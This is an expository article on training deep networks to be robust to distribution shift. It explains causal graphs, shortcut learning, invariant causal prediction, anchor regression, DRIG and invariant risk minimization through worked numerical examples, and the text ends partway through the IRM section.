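# Learning from Interventional and Multi-Environment Data to Make Deep Networks Robust to Distribution Shift

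## What are interventional data, and why do trained networks fail when the data change?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model is trained on and the data it is later used on. Deep neural networks often lose accuracy under such a shift, even when they did very well on held-out test data from the original source. One common reason is that some patterns predict the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. For instance, a network trained to name animals in photographs may rely on the background and misidentify an animal in an unusual place.

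Collecting more of the same data does little to fix this, because the misleading pattern is in the new data too. Researchers have therefore tried training on other kinds of data. Observational data come from a process that nobody alters while recording it. Interventional data come from the same process after someone has deliberately set or altered one of its variables. Data from several sources, such as different hospitals or countries, fall between the two. If a pattern holds in one dataset but not in another, a training algorithm can in principle detect the difference and stop relying on the pattern.

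### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph shows each variable as a point, with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Take photographs of cows and camels. Let $A$ be the species of the animal, $B$ the background and $X$ the finished image. Cows mostly graze on grass and camels mostly live in deserts, so species influences background, and the graph has an arrow from $A$ to $B$. The animal and the background both shape the pixels, which gives two more arrows, from $A$ to $X$ and from $B$ to $X$. In equations:

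$$B := f_B(A, U_B), \qquad X := g_X(A, B, U_X)$$

The sign $:=$ means that the right-hand side produces the left-hand side. $U_B$ and $U_X$ stand for everything else that matters, such as the weather or the angle of the camera. Each equation describes one mechanism, a separate piece of the process that generates the data.

A hard intervention on $B$ replaces $f_B$ with a rule for setting the background that doesn't depend on the species. For example, a photographer could toss a coin before each picture and lead the animal onto grass or sand accordingly. $A$ and $B$ are then independent, so the background no longer helps predict the species. The function $g_X$ is unchanged, so a cow on sand makes the same sort of picture whether it wandered there or was led. The distribution of images does change, because cows on sand used to be rare and are now as common as cows on grass.

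This is enough to make a network fail. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift*, built an artificial dataset on the same graph, made of points in a plane that form a windmill. $A$ determines which blade a point lies on, and $B$ determines its distance from the centre. $B$ copies $A$ in the observational data and is set by a fair coin flip in the interventional data. They trained a small network to recover both variables from 40,000 points, of which only 400 were interventional. It recovered $B$ almost perfectly on both kinds of data, but its accuracy on $A$ was 99.97% on observational data and 58.56% on interventional data. By construction, $A$ takes one of its two values 60% of the time, so always guessing that value would have been slightly more accurate.

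Each point in the plane corresponds to one combination of $A$ and $B$, so a point's position determines $A$. But the boundary between the two values of $A$ is a complicated curve, and the boundary for $B$ is simpler. Sreekumar and Boddeti argue that the network learned $B$ and used it to predict $A$, which works as long as one is a copy of the other.

*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021), a survey of what causal models could offer machine learning, defines a hard intervention as one that fixes a variable at a constant. Like a hard intervention, the coin toss removes the arrow into $B$. A soft intervention changes the mechanism and may leave the arrow in place. For example, if farmers move a tenth of their herds to the coast, cows appear on sand more often, but the background still depends on the species.

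It also matters whether anyone knows the intervention target, the variable that the intervention sets or alters. The photographer with the coin knows that the target was the background. Someone who receives two folders of photographs from two countries knows at most that something differs between them. Schölkopf and colleagues describe such data as observational in one sense, because the recipient collected them passively, and interventional in another, because something changed in the process that produced them.

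Some papers use "data intervention" for any change to a training set. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) delete, upweight or rewrite examples used to fine-tune language models, and they call the examples they select "intervention targets". In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) edit documents in a language model's training text and retrain on the result. Both papers study the causal effect of the training data on the finished model. But a dataset edited in this way need not be interventional in the sense of the coin toss, where someone sets a variable in the process that generates the examples.

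### Environments

An environment is a source or condition of data collection with its own distribution, such as a hospital, a country, a year or a laboratory batch. Benchmarks often call it a domain. Schölkopf and colleagues count differences between environments as interventions even when nobody intended them. In their example of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland, the joint distribution of altitude and temperature differs because the two countries have different spreads of altitude. The physical mechanism by which altitude affects temperature is nearly the same in both. A model of temperature given altitude should therefore carry over between the countries, while a model of altitude given temperature should not.

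That example is an easy case for the theory because only one mechanism changes. Schölkopf and colleagues hypothesize that small changes in a distribution usually affect only a few mechanisms. That's a reasonable guess about small changes, but a move to a new environment may be a large one. Sreekumar and Boddeti likewise note that a shift between environments is more general than a shift caused by an intervention.

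Moving a wildlife camera to a new place can change several features of its pictures at once. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, trained an image classifier on pictures from ten fixed cameras in the American Southwest. It misclassified 19.06% of the animals in pictures taken at the same places on other days, and 41.04% at nine new places in the same region. The background hardly varies at a fixed camera, which makes it easy to memorize, so Beery and colleagues also trained and tested a classifier on images cropped to the animal. Error rates fell to 8.14% at familiar places and 19.56% at new ones. The rate still more than doubled at new places, which suggests that the background was only part of the problem, although the crops kept a little of it. Camera type, lighting and viewpoint also vary from site to site, as does the mix of species, though the overall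 mix was similar across the new and old places.

### Why ordinary training picks up shortcuts

The usual way to train a network is empirical risk minimization, or ERM. It takes all the training examples $(x_i, y_i)$, each an input with its correct label, and looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss as small as possible:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

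The loss $\ell$ measures how wrong the prediction is on one example. Training favors any feature that lowers the average loss, and the formula has no term for whether that feature will still predict the label next year or in another country.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, called the resulting failures shortcut learning. A shortcut is a decision rule that performs well on new data from the training distribution but fails on data from a different one. In one of their examples, a classifier detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others. They also trained a small network to tell stars from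 moons in images where shape, size or position alone was enough to distinguish them. The network used position. People would have expected it to use shape, but nothing in the training data favoured shape.

Geirhos and colleagues add that shortcuts do not disappear when a dataset grows by several orders of magnitude. If most photographs of cows show them on grass, most cow photographs in a much larger collection will too.

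Cows are a standard example in this field. Beery and colleagues ran a few photographs through a commercial image tagger, which gave "cow" a confidence of 0.99 for cows in an alpine pasture. For cows on a beach, its top five labels described water, the seashore and the absence of people, and did not include "cow". This is only an anecdote about one product in 2018, but Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, turned it into the thought experiment with cows and camels and used it to separate two kinds of feature. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data, but its relation to the label changes elsewhere. Grass is an example, since it might appear behind 80% of the cows in one country and 90% in another. A stable feature, as one hopes a cow's shape is, has the same relation to the label in every environment under consideration. Arjovsky and colleagues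 point out that the standard habit of shuffling all the data together hides the difference between countries, and so destroys the evidence that grass is spurious.

Suppose a training set has equal numbers of cows and camels, and the background matches the species in 95% of the pictures of each. A classifier that uses only the background, labeling grass "cow" and sand "camel", is correct on 95% of the training pictures.

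| Group | Share of training data | Share after a coin toss for the background | Accuracy of the background-only classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 47.5% | 25% | 100% |
| Camel on sand | 47.5% | 25% | 100% |
| Cow on sand | 2.5% | 25% | 0% |
| Camel on grass | 2.5% | 25% | 0% |
| All pictures | 100% | 100% | 95% before the coin toss, 50% after |

A classifier that uses only the animal's shape and is right 90% of the time in every group would score 90% both before and after the coin toss. That makes it a much better choice for anyone unsure where the next photographs will come from. But if the loss counts errors, ERM selects the background classifier, because it is 95% accurate on the training data and the shape classifier is only 90% accurate.

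The classifier does no better when it can use both features. Suppose a picture shows a shape that looks like a cow on a background of sand. In the training data, the sand gives odds of 19 to 1 for a camel, and the shape gives odds of 9 to 1 for a cow. If the two features err independently, the combined odds are 19 to 9 for a camel. The best guess therefore follows the background whenever the two disagree, and the classifier still scores 95% before the coin toss and 50% after it. ERM is working as intended here, because "camel" is the more probable label under the training distribution.

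Large networks behave slightly differently because they have enough parameters to fit the exceptions too. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) restates the hypothesis that a network quickly learns a simple pattern that covers most of the examples, then memorizes the minority that contradict it. Results from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, fit that description. They created the Waterbirds dataset by pasting photographs of birds onto land and water backgrounds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. An ERM network classified every training image correctly, including those 56. On new images, it scored 97.3% on average but 60.0% on the combination of bird and background where it did worst. The network evidently learned something about birds, since using the background alone would have scored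 zero on that combination, but the average obscures how much it still relied on the background.

### Worst-group and out-of-distribution accuracy

The average in the Waterbirds result is in-distribution accuracy, which is accuracy on new data from the training distribution. Two other measures show the failure, and robustness papers usually report at least one of them.

Worst-group accuracy starts by dividing the examples into groups, where a group contains all the examples that share one combination of label and attribute, such as waterbirds on land. It is the accuracy on whichever group comes out lowest:

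$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g}\; P\big(f(x) = y \mid \text{group } g\big)$$

For the background-only classifier, this is 0%. Out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on data from a distribution other than the training one, so it depends on which distribution the tester picks. The same classifier scores 50% when backgrounds are assigned by coin toss, and would score 0% if every cow stood on sand and every camel on grass.

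Average accuracy and worst-environment accuracy suit different kinds of shift. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, separates domain generalization from subpopulation shift. In domain generalization, the test environments are absent from the training data, and the usual score is the average over the test data. For example, one dataset has tumour images from some hospitals for training and from a different hospital for testing. In subpopulation shift, every test environment also appears in the training data and only the proportions change, and the usual score is the accuracy in the worst environment. In one satellite-image example, a model that identifies land use is right for 55.3% of the images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa, so its worst-region accuracy is 32.8%.

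Accuracy on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it can't fall below worst-group accuracy. But this assumes that the images within each group stay the same. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) includes a test that changes the mix of bird species within the smallest groups of Waterbirds. Most of the existing methods in the comparison lost a noticeable amount of worst-group accuracy. High worst-group accuracy on known groups is therefore weak evidence that a network will perform well in an environment with new cameras or new species.

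### What a training algorithm can know about the change

To do better than ERM, an algorithm needs some information that the pooled examples lack. Three training signals can supply it.

Environment labels record where each example came from, such as the country where a photograph was taken. They are often easy to obtain, because hospitals and cameras tend to record the source of their data anyway, but they don't identify what differs between the sources. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) uses these labels to look for a representation of the input on which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment.

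Group labels record each image's class and attribute together, such as "cow on sand". To create them, someone has to suspect in advance that the background could mislead the network and annotate it for every training image. Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) uses these labels to minimize the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss.

Known intervention targets identify which variable someone set and in which examples. For instance, a coin flip might have decided the background in one batch. Getting this information usually requires control over the process that generates the data, so interventional examples tend to be scarce. Knowing the target tells us that the background is independent of the species in that batch, which is a fact about the causal graph. RepLIn, the training method that Sreekumar and Boddeti propose, requires the network's internal representations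 to reflect that independence.

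## Why should a predictor that is stable under interventions be robust?

Environment labels, group labels and known intervention targets all help an algorithm to tell stable features from spurious ones. That is only worth doing if predictors built on stable features are robust, and causal theory gives an argument that they are. A system of three variables is enough to work through it:

$$X_1 := U_1, \qquad Y := X_1 + N_Y, \qquad X_2 := Y + N_2$$

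The terms $U_1$, $N_Y$ and $N_2$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. $X_1$ causes $Y$, which causes $X_2$. For instance, $X_1$ could be a patient's exposure to a toxin, $Y$ the resulting liver damage, and $X_2$ a blood test reading.

Least squares, which is ERM for a linear model with squared error, predicts $Y$ by $0.5X_1 + 0.5X_2$. Its error is $0.5N_Y - 0.5N_2$, so its mean squared error is 0.5. Predicting $Y$ by $X_1$ alone gives an error of $N_Y$ and a mean squared error of 1. Including the blood test, $X_2$, therefore halves the mean squared error on data from the same source.

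Suppose the machine breaks and prints random numbers with mean zero and variance $v$. This is a hard intervention on $X_2$. The least-squares predictor's error is now $0.5X_1 + N_Y - 0.5X_2$, so its mean squared error is $1.25 + 0.25v$. At $v = 3$ the readings have the same variance as before, so checking their variance would not reveal the fault, but the mean squared error is 2.0, the same as always predicting the average of $Y$. At $v = 100$ it is 26.25. The predictor that uses only $X_1$ still has a mean squared error of 1, whatever the machine prints.

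### Invariant causal prediction

In practice nobody hands over the causal graph, so the analyst has to find out which variables to trust. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, proposed a way to do this with data from several environments. They assume that some set $S^*$ of predictors, with coefficients $\beta^*$ that are zero outside $S^*$, satisfies the same equation in every environment $e$:

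$$Y^e = \mu + X^e\beta^* + \varepsilon^e, \qquad \varepsilon^e \text{ independent of } X^e_{S^*}$$

The error $\varepsilon^e$ must have the same distribution in every environment, while the predictors may have any distribution. Peters and colleagues show that in a linear causal model, the direct causes of $Y$ satisfy this condition when used as the predictors, provided that nobody intervenes on $Y$. The analyst needs to know which environment each example came from, but not which variables differ between environments.

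The method has three steps:

1. For every subset $S$ of the predictors, test whether a single regression of $Y$ on $X_S$ fits all environments. A fast version of the test fits one regression to the pooled data and then checks whether the residuals have the same mean and variance in each environment.
2. Discard every subset that fails the test at significance level $\alpha$.
3. Report the variables that appear in all the remaining subsets, that is, their intersection $\hat S$.

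The guarantee is that $\hat S$ contains only members of $S^*$ with high probability:

$$P(\hat S \subseteq S^*) \geq 1 - \alpha$$

This holds because the test wrongly rejects $S^*$ with probability at most $\alpha$, and whenever it doesn't reject $S^*$, the intersection is a subset of $S^*$.

The table below gives the results for the blood-test example with unlimited data. One column compares ordinary data with data from the broken machine, another compares it with data from a population whose exposure varies more, and the last uses all three environments.

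| Subset | Broken machine only | Different exposure only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No predictors | passes | fails | fails |
| $X_1$ | passes | passes | passes |
| $X_2$ | fails | fails | fails |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | fails | passes | fails |
| Intersection | empty | $X_1$ | $X_1$ |

In the first column, the method reports nothing even though breaking the machine shows that $X_2$ is unreliable. Liver damage has the same distribution in both environments, so the subset with no predictors also passes. The method is cautious about claiming causes. With a single environment it always returns the empty set, apart from errors in the tests, and *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) notes that the intersection often collapses to the empty set even with several environments. That paper computes a probability for each subset instead of accepting or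 rejecting it.

The number of subsets of predictors is another obstacle. Thirty predictors have more than a billion subsets, and Wu and colleagues had to develop an approximation to avoid listing them all. Photographs are even harder to handle because they have no variable for "shape" or "background", and a single pixel means little on its own. IRM therefore learns the features as well as testing them.

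### The worst-case argument

The argument for predicting from direct causes doesn't depend on how one found them. Suppose $Y := f(X_{\text{pa}}) + N_Y$, where $X_{\text{pa}}$ are the direct causes of $Y$ and $N_Y$ is independent of them, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Suppose interventions can change any variable except $Y$.

The predictor $f(X_{\text{pa}})$ always misses by exactly $N_Y$, so its error is $\sigma^2$ under every such intervention. Some other predictor $g$ may do better in many environments. But consider an intervention that sets every direct effect of $Y$ at random, as the broken machine did. The inputs then contain no information about $N_Y$, and the error of $g$ is

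$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - g(X))^2\big] = \sigma^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[(f(X_{\text{pa}}) - g(X))^2\big] \geq \sigma^2$$

So every predictor has a worst-case error of at least $\sigma^2$, and the causal predictor attains that minimum. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) states that, in the linear case, the causal coefficients are the ones that minimize the largest squared error over a rich enough class of environments.

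The argument requires that the mechanism that produces $Y$ stay the same. If a new treatment lowers everyone's liver damage by 3 units at the same exposure, the mean squared error of the predictor based on exposure rises from 1 to 10. The argument also requires that $Y$ and its direct causes have no hidden common cause, because such a cause would make $N_Y$ depend on $X_{\text{pa}}$. Heavy drinking would break this condition if people who drink more also tend to have jobs with more exposure to the toxin.

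The argument doesn't require the predictors to be direct causes of the label, so it can also apply to image classification. In the example of cows and camels, the species causes the picture, so none of the inputs is a direct cause of the label. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015) proves more generally that, for any subset $S$ of the predictors, predicting by $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S]$ minimizes the worst-case squared error over all distributions in which $Y$ given $X_S$ is the same as in training. The relation between species and shape could meet this condition if the proportions of the species and the way they produce shapes both stay the same.

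This theorem doesn't help to choose among several stable subsets, as *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) points out. If only the exposure changes, both $\{X_1\}$ and $\{X_1, X_2\}$ are stable, and discarding the blood test would double the error with no benefit. The 2026 paper gives conditions under which the best choice is the "stable blanket", roughly the most informative set of variables that leaves out any effect of $Y$ that someone intervenes on and everything downstream of that effect. In one of the paper's examples, choosing the stable subset with the lowest training error gives a worst-case error of 3/4, while the stable blanket gives 2/3. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) also finds that using every stable variable is not always the most robust option, and proposes estimating the worst-case error of each subset and choosing the subset with the smallest.

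### The price of full robustness, and bounded interventions

A hospital that drops the blood test has an error of 1 every day, when it could have had 0.5 on each day the machine works. Accepting the higher error is sensible if the machine might print random numbers, but it gives up a lot if the worst that happens is poor calibration.

Poor calibration adds an error to the reading without destroying it. Let $X_2 := Y + N_2 + \text{shift}$, where the shift has mean square $s$ and is independent of everything else. A predictor of the form $(1-b)X_1 + bX_2$ then has the error

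$$(1-b)^2 + b^2(1+s)$$

which is smallest at $b = 1/(2+s)$. The best weight on the blood test falls gradually as the possible shifts grow, and only reaches zero in the limit.

| Predictor | $s = 0$ | $s = 2$ | $s = 8$ | $s = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5X_1 + 0.5X_2$ (least squares) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 25.5 |
| $0.75X_1 + 0.25X_2$ | 0.625 | 0.75 | 1.125 | 6.875 |
| $X_1$ | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

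For shifts up to $s = 2$, the compromise in the middle row has the lowest possible worst-case error, 0.75. It adds little error when the machine is well calibrated, and the causal predictor does better than it only when $s$ exceeds 6.

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, gave a method that finds such compromises from data. It uses an anchor $A$, a variable that influences the system from outside and that nothing in the system influences, such as the laboratory or batch in which an example was recorded. The coefficients minimize

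$$\mathbb{E}\big[\big((\mathrm{Id} - P_A)(Y - X^\top b)\big)^2\big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\big(P_A(Y - X^\top b)\big)^2\big]$$

$P_A$ is the linear projection onto $A$, and $\mathrm{Id}$ is the identity. When the anchor is an environment label, $P_A$ replaces each residual with the average residual in its environment. The first term therefore measures how much residuals vary within environments, and the second measures how much their averages differ between environments. The parameter $\gamma$ sets the weight on those differences.

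At $\gamma = 1$, the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the method is least squares. At $\gamma = 0$, it ignores differences between environments. As $\gamma$ goes to infinity, it approaches instrumental variables regression, a method from econometrics that uses only the variation in $X$ that comes from $A$. Instrumental variables regression recovers the causal coefficients if $A$ affects $Y$ only through $X$, is unrelated to any hidden cause, and moves $X$ in enough different ways.

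Suppose half the blood tests come from a laboratory whose machine reads 1 too high and half from one whose machine reads 1 too low. The anchor regression objective is then $(1-b)^2 + b^2 + \gamma b^2$, which is smallest at $b = 1/(2+\gamma)$. Setting $\gamma = 2$ gives the compromise in the table. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove more generally that, in a linear causal model, the objective equals the worst-case error over all shifts in the directions that the anchor moved in training, with mean squares up to $\gamma$ times as large as those in training. This guarantee holds even if the anchor directly affects $Y$ or a hidden variable, although the data then no longer determine the causal coefficients.

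Anchor regression only detects differences in averages. Suppose one laboratory's machine is accurate and the other's adds random noise with mean zero and variance 1. The average residual is then zero in both, the penalty vanishes, and the result is least squares for every $\gamma$. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, proposed a method called DRIG that also uses differences in variance. Write $R_e(b)$ for the mean squared error in environment $e$, and let environment 0 be the one with the weakest interventions. DRIG minimizes

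$$R_0(b) + \gamma \sum_e \omega_e \big(R_e(b) - R_0(b)\big)$$

where the weights $\omega_e$ add up to 1. At $\gamma = 0$ this is least squares on environment 0 alone, and at $\gamma = 1$ it is least squares on all the data. In the example with the noisy machine and equal weights, $\gamma = 4$ gives the blood test a weight of 0.25, while anchor regression is stuck at 0.4.

The guarantee follows from how errors behave in a linear causal model. There the residual is a weighted sum $w_b^\top \varepsilon^e$ of the noise terms of all the variables, and the weights $w_b$ depend on $b$ but not on the environment. Write $S_e = \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon^e \varepsilon^{e\top}]$ for the matrix of second moments of the noise. Then $R_e(b) = w_b^\top S_e w_b$, and the whole objective is

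$$w_b^\top \Big[S_0 + \gamma \sum_e \omega_e (S_e - S_0)\Big] w_b$$

This is the error in an environment whose second-moment matrix is the one in brackets. No environment with a smaller second-moment matrix can have a larger error, so DRIG minimizes the worst-case error over all such environments. Here, one matrix is smaller than another if the second minus the first is positive semidefinite. Shen and colleagues assume that $S_0$ is smaller than every other $S_e$, though they also prove versions of the result under a weaker condition.

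With two environments, anchor regression protects against shifts in at most two dimensions. DRIG protects against shifts in every direction if the noise in every variable differs between the two environments. Group DRO can treat environments as groups and minimize the largest $R_e(b)$, but Shen and colleagues point out that this can't protect against shifts larger than those in training.

DRIG and anchor regression both leave the choice of $\gamma$ to the user. Without data from the test environment, the user has to judge how much larger future shifts will be than past ones. Alternatives such as least squares, which amounts to $\gamma = 1$, involve the same judgment implicitly, so I would not call this the weak point of the approach in practice.

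### Hidden causes

The case for the causal predictor weakens further when a common cause is hidden. Rothenhäusler and colleagues use a system where $H$ is hidden and $A$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability:

$$X := A + H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y := X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y$$

One can think of $X$ and $Y$ as the activity of two genes, and of $H$ as the activity of a third, unmeasured gene that regulates both. $H$ and the noise terms each have variance 1. Raising $X$ by one unit raises $Y$ by one, so the causal coefficient is 1. Least squares gives about 1.67 because $X$ tends to be high when $H$ is high, and $H$ also raises $Y$.

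If $A$ no longer acts and an intervention shifts $X$ by $t$ instead, the causal predictor has an error of 5 for every $t$. The least-squares error is about $3.22 + 0.44t^2$, so the causal predictor is better only when the shift exceeds 2, twice the size of the shifts in training. Anchor regression with $\gamma = 5$ has an error of about $4.02 + 0.08t^2$, which is lower than the causal predictor's up to a shift of about 3.5.

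If the shift changes $H$ instead, the causal predictor does worse than least squares however strong the shift is. Its error is $5 + 4t^2$, compared with $3.22 + 1.78t^2$ for least squares. The causal coefficient describes only the effect of $X$ on $Y$, and a change in $H$ affects $Y$ through a path that does not include $X$.

*A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) identifies cases in which the causal predictor is optimal in the worst case despite hidden confounding. This holds if the possible interventions include one that makes $X$ independent of the hidden confounders $H$, as a hard intervention on $X$ does. It also holds in a linear system if shifts can grow without limit in every direction of $X$. In other cases, another predictor may do better.

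Bellot and van der Schaar (2022), in *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization*, draw a similar conclusion and show how to find the causal coefficients anyway. In the gene example, the average of $X(Y - bX)$, which is proportional to the gradient of the squared error, equals $2 + (1-b)\,\mathbb{E}[X^2]$. Least squares makes this average zero, which requires a different $b$ whenever $\mathbb{E}[X^2]$ changes. At the causal value $b = 1$, it equals 2 in every environment in which only $X$ has shifted. The gradient of a causal predictor is thus equal across environments but need not be zero. In a test with true coefficients of 0 and 1, ERM estimated 0.91 and −1.02, while requiring equal gradients gave 0.01 and 0.95. Their training method adds a penalty for unequal gradients to the average loss, and a small penalty gives a predictor between the ERM and equal-gradient solutions.

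A compromise of this kind is still one fixed predictor for all future environments. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, propose to choose the variables anew in each environment. They set out to explain why predictors restricted to causal variables often fail to beat ERM on real data, and their answer is that some of the causes are usually missing from the dataset. In their main example,

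$$Y := C_1 + C_2 + \varepsilon_Y, \qquad X := C_1 - C_2 + \varepsilon_X$$

$C_1$ is hidden, and all four source terms have variance 1. $X$ doesn't cause $Y$, but it is a proxy for $C_1$. Without any shift, the error is 2 when predicting from $C_2$ alone and 1.5 when using $X$ as well. If noise is then added to $X$, the predictor fitted with $X$ remains better until the variance of the added noise reaches 2, and is worse beyond that. But if the mean of $C_1$ moves by $m$, the error grows by $m^2$ without the proxy and by only $0.25m^2$ with it. No subset of the observed variables is stable under that change, so a search for stable subsets would return nothing.

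These shifts leave different traces in the inputs. Noise in $X$ raises its variance relative to that of $C_2$, which anyone can measure without labels. Zuo and Wang's algorithm exploits this:

1. Fit one predictor for each candidate subset of variables, on the pooled training data.
2. In each training environment, record the error of every predictor and a summary of the inputs, such as their variances and correlations.
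3. Train a selector that takes the summary and chooses, or averages, the predictors so that the average error over training environments is low.
4. In a new environment, compute the summary from unlabeled inputs and let the selector choose.

The guarantee bounds how much worse the learned selector is than the best one in its class, for new environments drawn at random from the same source as the training environments. The selector can learn when to drop the proxy only if the proxy fails in some training environments. No summary of the inputs helps if a shift in the hidden cause and a shift in its proxy look alike in the inputs but require different variables. The method beat fixed choices of variables in simulations and two applications, though only by a small margin in predicting income from census data. The method needs a batch of inputs from the new environment before it can predict, which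 strict domain generalization doesn't allow.

### Does robustness require a causal model?

Causal knowledge is one way to obtain robustness. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a kind of converse: a sufficiently robust agent must have learned a causal model. Here an agent is anything that chooses a decision to maximize a utility, so a classifier is an agent whose decision is its predicted label. An agent's regret in an environment is the gap between the best achievable utility and the utility it achieves.

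The theorem requires strong assumptions. The decision must not influence the variables that determine the utility, which holds for prediction but not for a robot that moves objects. The best decision must depend on the distribution of the environment. Above all, the agent must have low regret under every local intervention on every variable in the system, including hidden ones and $Y$ itself, and under every random mixture of such interventions. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, such as fixing its value or adding a constant. The agent is told which intervention took place.

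Under these assumptions, except in some finely tuned cases, an observer can use the agent's decisions alone to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of all variables that influence the utility. The reconstruction is exact if the regret is zero. If the regret is small, the error in the probabilities grows in proportion to it, and the reconstructed graph may omit weak arrows.

An agent's decisions can reveal the effects of interventions. Suppose an agent must guess whether $Y$ is 0 or 1 without seeing $X$, and an observer wants to know $q$, the probability that $Y = 1$ when someone sets $X$ to 1. The observer tells the agent that someone will set $X$ to 1 with probability $p$ and will otherwise set $Y$ to 0. The probability that $Y = 1$ is then $pq$, and an optimal agent switches its guess from 0 to 1 when $pq$ passes one half. If it switches at $p = 0.625$, then $q$ must be 0.8.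 Repeating this with $X$ set to 0 and comparing the two probabilities shows whether $X$ affects $Y$. Richens and Everitt's proof also involves finding the mixtures of interventions at which the best decision changes.

Good out-of-distribution accuracy does not show that a network contains a causal model. A benchmark with a handful of test environments covers very few of the interventions that the theorem requires. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer shifts still implies some causal knowledge, but their theorems don't establish how much. Even reconstructing the full causal model would not show that the network stores anything like a graph internally, because the observer extracts the model from the network's decisions across many interventions.

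Low regret everywhere is also a much stricter requirement than low worst-case error. In the blood-test example, the predictor that uses only $X_1$ is optimal in the worst case, but when the machine works its error is 1 and the best possible error is 0.5. It would therefore fail the theorem's condition, and it encodes nothing about how $Y$ affects the blood test. *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, a follow-up cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), claims the result for tasks in which decisions influence the environment. That would remove one of the theorem's assumptions, but the theorem would still require low regret everywhere.

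The theorem also doesn't show that training produces such agents. Richens and Everitt write that training on many environments creates an incentive to learn a causal model, but that the incentive doesn't help if the training data don't determine the model. For example, data on $X$ and $Y$ from a single distribution generally fit both "$X$ causes $Y$" and "$Y$ causes $X$". An agent that has to cope with interventions on either variable needs to know which is true, and it can't learn this from any amount of such data without further assumptions.

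## How is a network trained to use what is stable across environments?

Invariant causal prediction can only succeed if some subset of the input variables is stable. With pixels there may be no such subset. To see why, suppose the hospital's records contain neither the toxin exposure $X_1$ nor the blood test $X_2$, but only two mixtures of them:

$$P := X_1 + X_2, \qquad Q := X_1 - X_2$$

With data from all three environments in that example, every subset of $P$ and $Q$ fails the test. The nonempty subsets fail because both mixtures contain the unreliable blood test, and the empty subset fails because exposure varies. The average of $P$ and $Q$ is still $X_1$, which predicts liver damage as reliably as before, but the algorithm has to compute that average to use it.

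Photographs pose the same problem on a larger scale, since a cow's shape and the grass behind it both affect thousands of pixels. Arjovsky and colleagues add that it makes little sense to look for the causes of the label among the pixels, because causation runs between the things in front of the camera. Their method, IRM, therefore learns its own features.

### One classifier for every environment

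IRM divides the network into two parts. A representation $\Phi$ turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$ predicts the label from those features. Write $R_e$ for the average loss in environment $e$. IRM then solves

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e} R_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every training environment } e$$

The constraint means that freezing the representation and retraining the classifier on any one environment would not lower the loss there. Suppose the representation keeps only the background, and grass indicates a cow with probability 0.8 in one country and 0.9 in another. The best classifier then differs between the countries, so this representation violates the constraint. A representation that outputs the same number for every picture can satisfy the constraint, but it predicts badly. IRM selects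 the representation with the lowest total loss among those that satisfy the constraint.

The constraint has a simple reading in terms of probabilities. The standard loss for classification is cross-entropy, which is $-\log p$ when the network gives the correct label probability $p$. Under this loss, the best possible classifier outputs the true probability of each label given the features. One classifier can be optimal everywhere only if those probabilities are the same everywhere. Lopez-Paz writes this as

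$$Y \perp E \mid \Phi(X)$$

where $E$ is the environment. To someone who already knows the features, the country where the photograph was taken gives no further information about the label. This assumes that $w$ can be any function of the features.

With squared error, only the average of $Y$ given the features has to match across environments, so the amount of noise may vary. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with the blood-test equations, but set the variances of $X_1$ and the noise in $Y$ to 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Predicting from $X_1$ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both environments. Predicting from both variables gives $X_2$ a coefficient of 0.91 in the first and 0.95 in the second, so a representation that keeps both variables fails the requirement. Invariant causal prediction would reject even $X_1$, because the errors have a larger variance in the second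 environment.

### A penalty that a network can train on

IRM takes a lot of computation to solve as stated, because checking the constraint means training a new classifier in every environment each time $\Phi$ changes. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace the constraint with a penalty on how far $w$ is from optimal.

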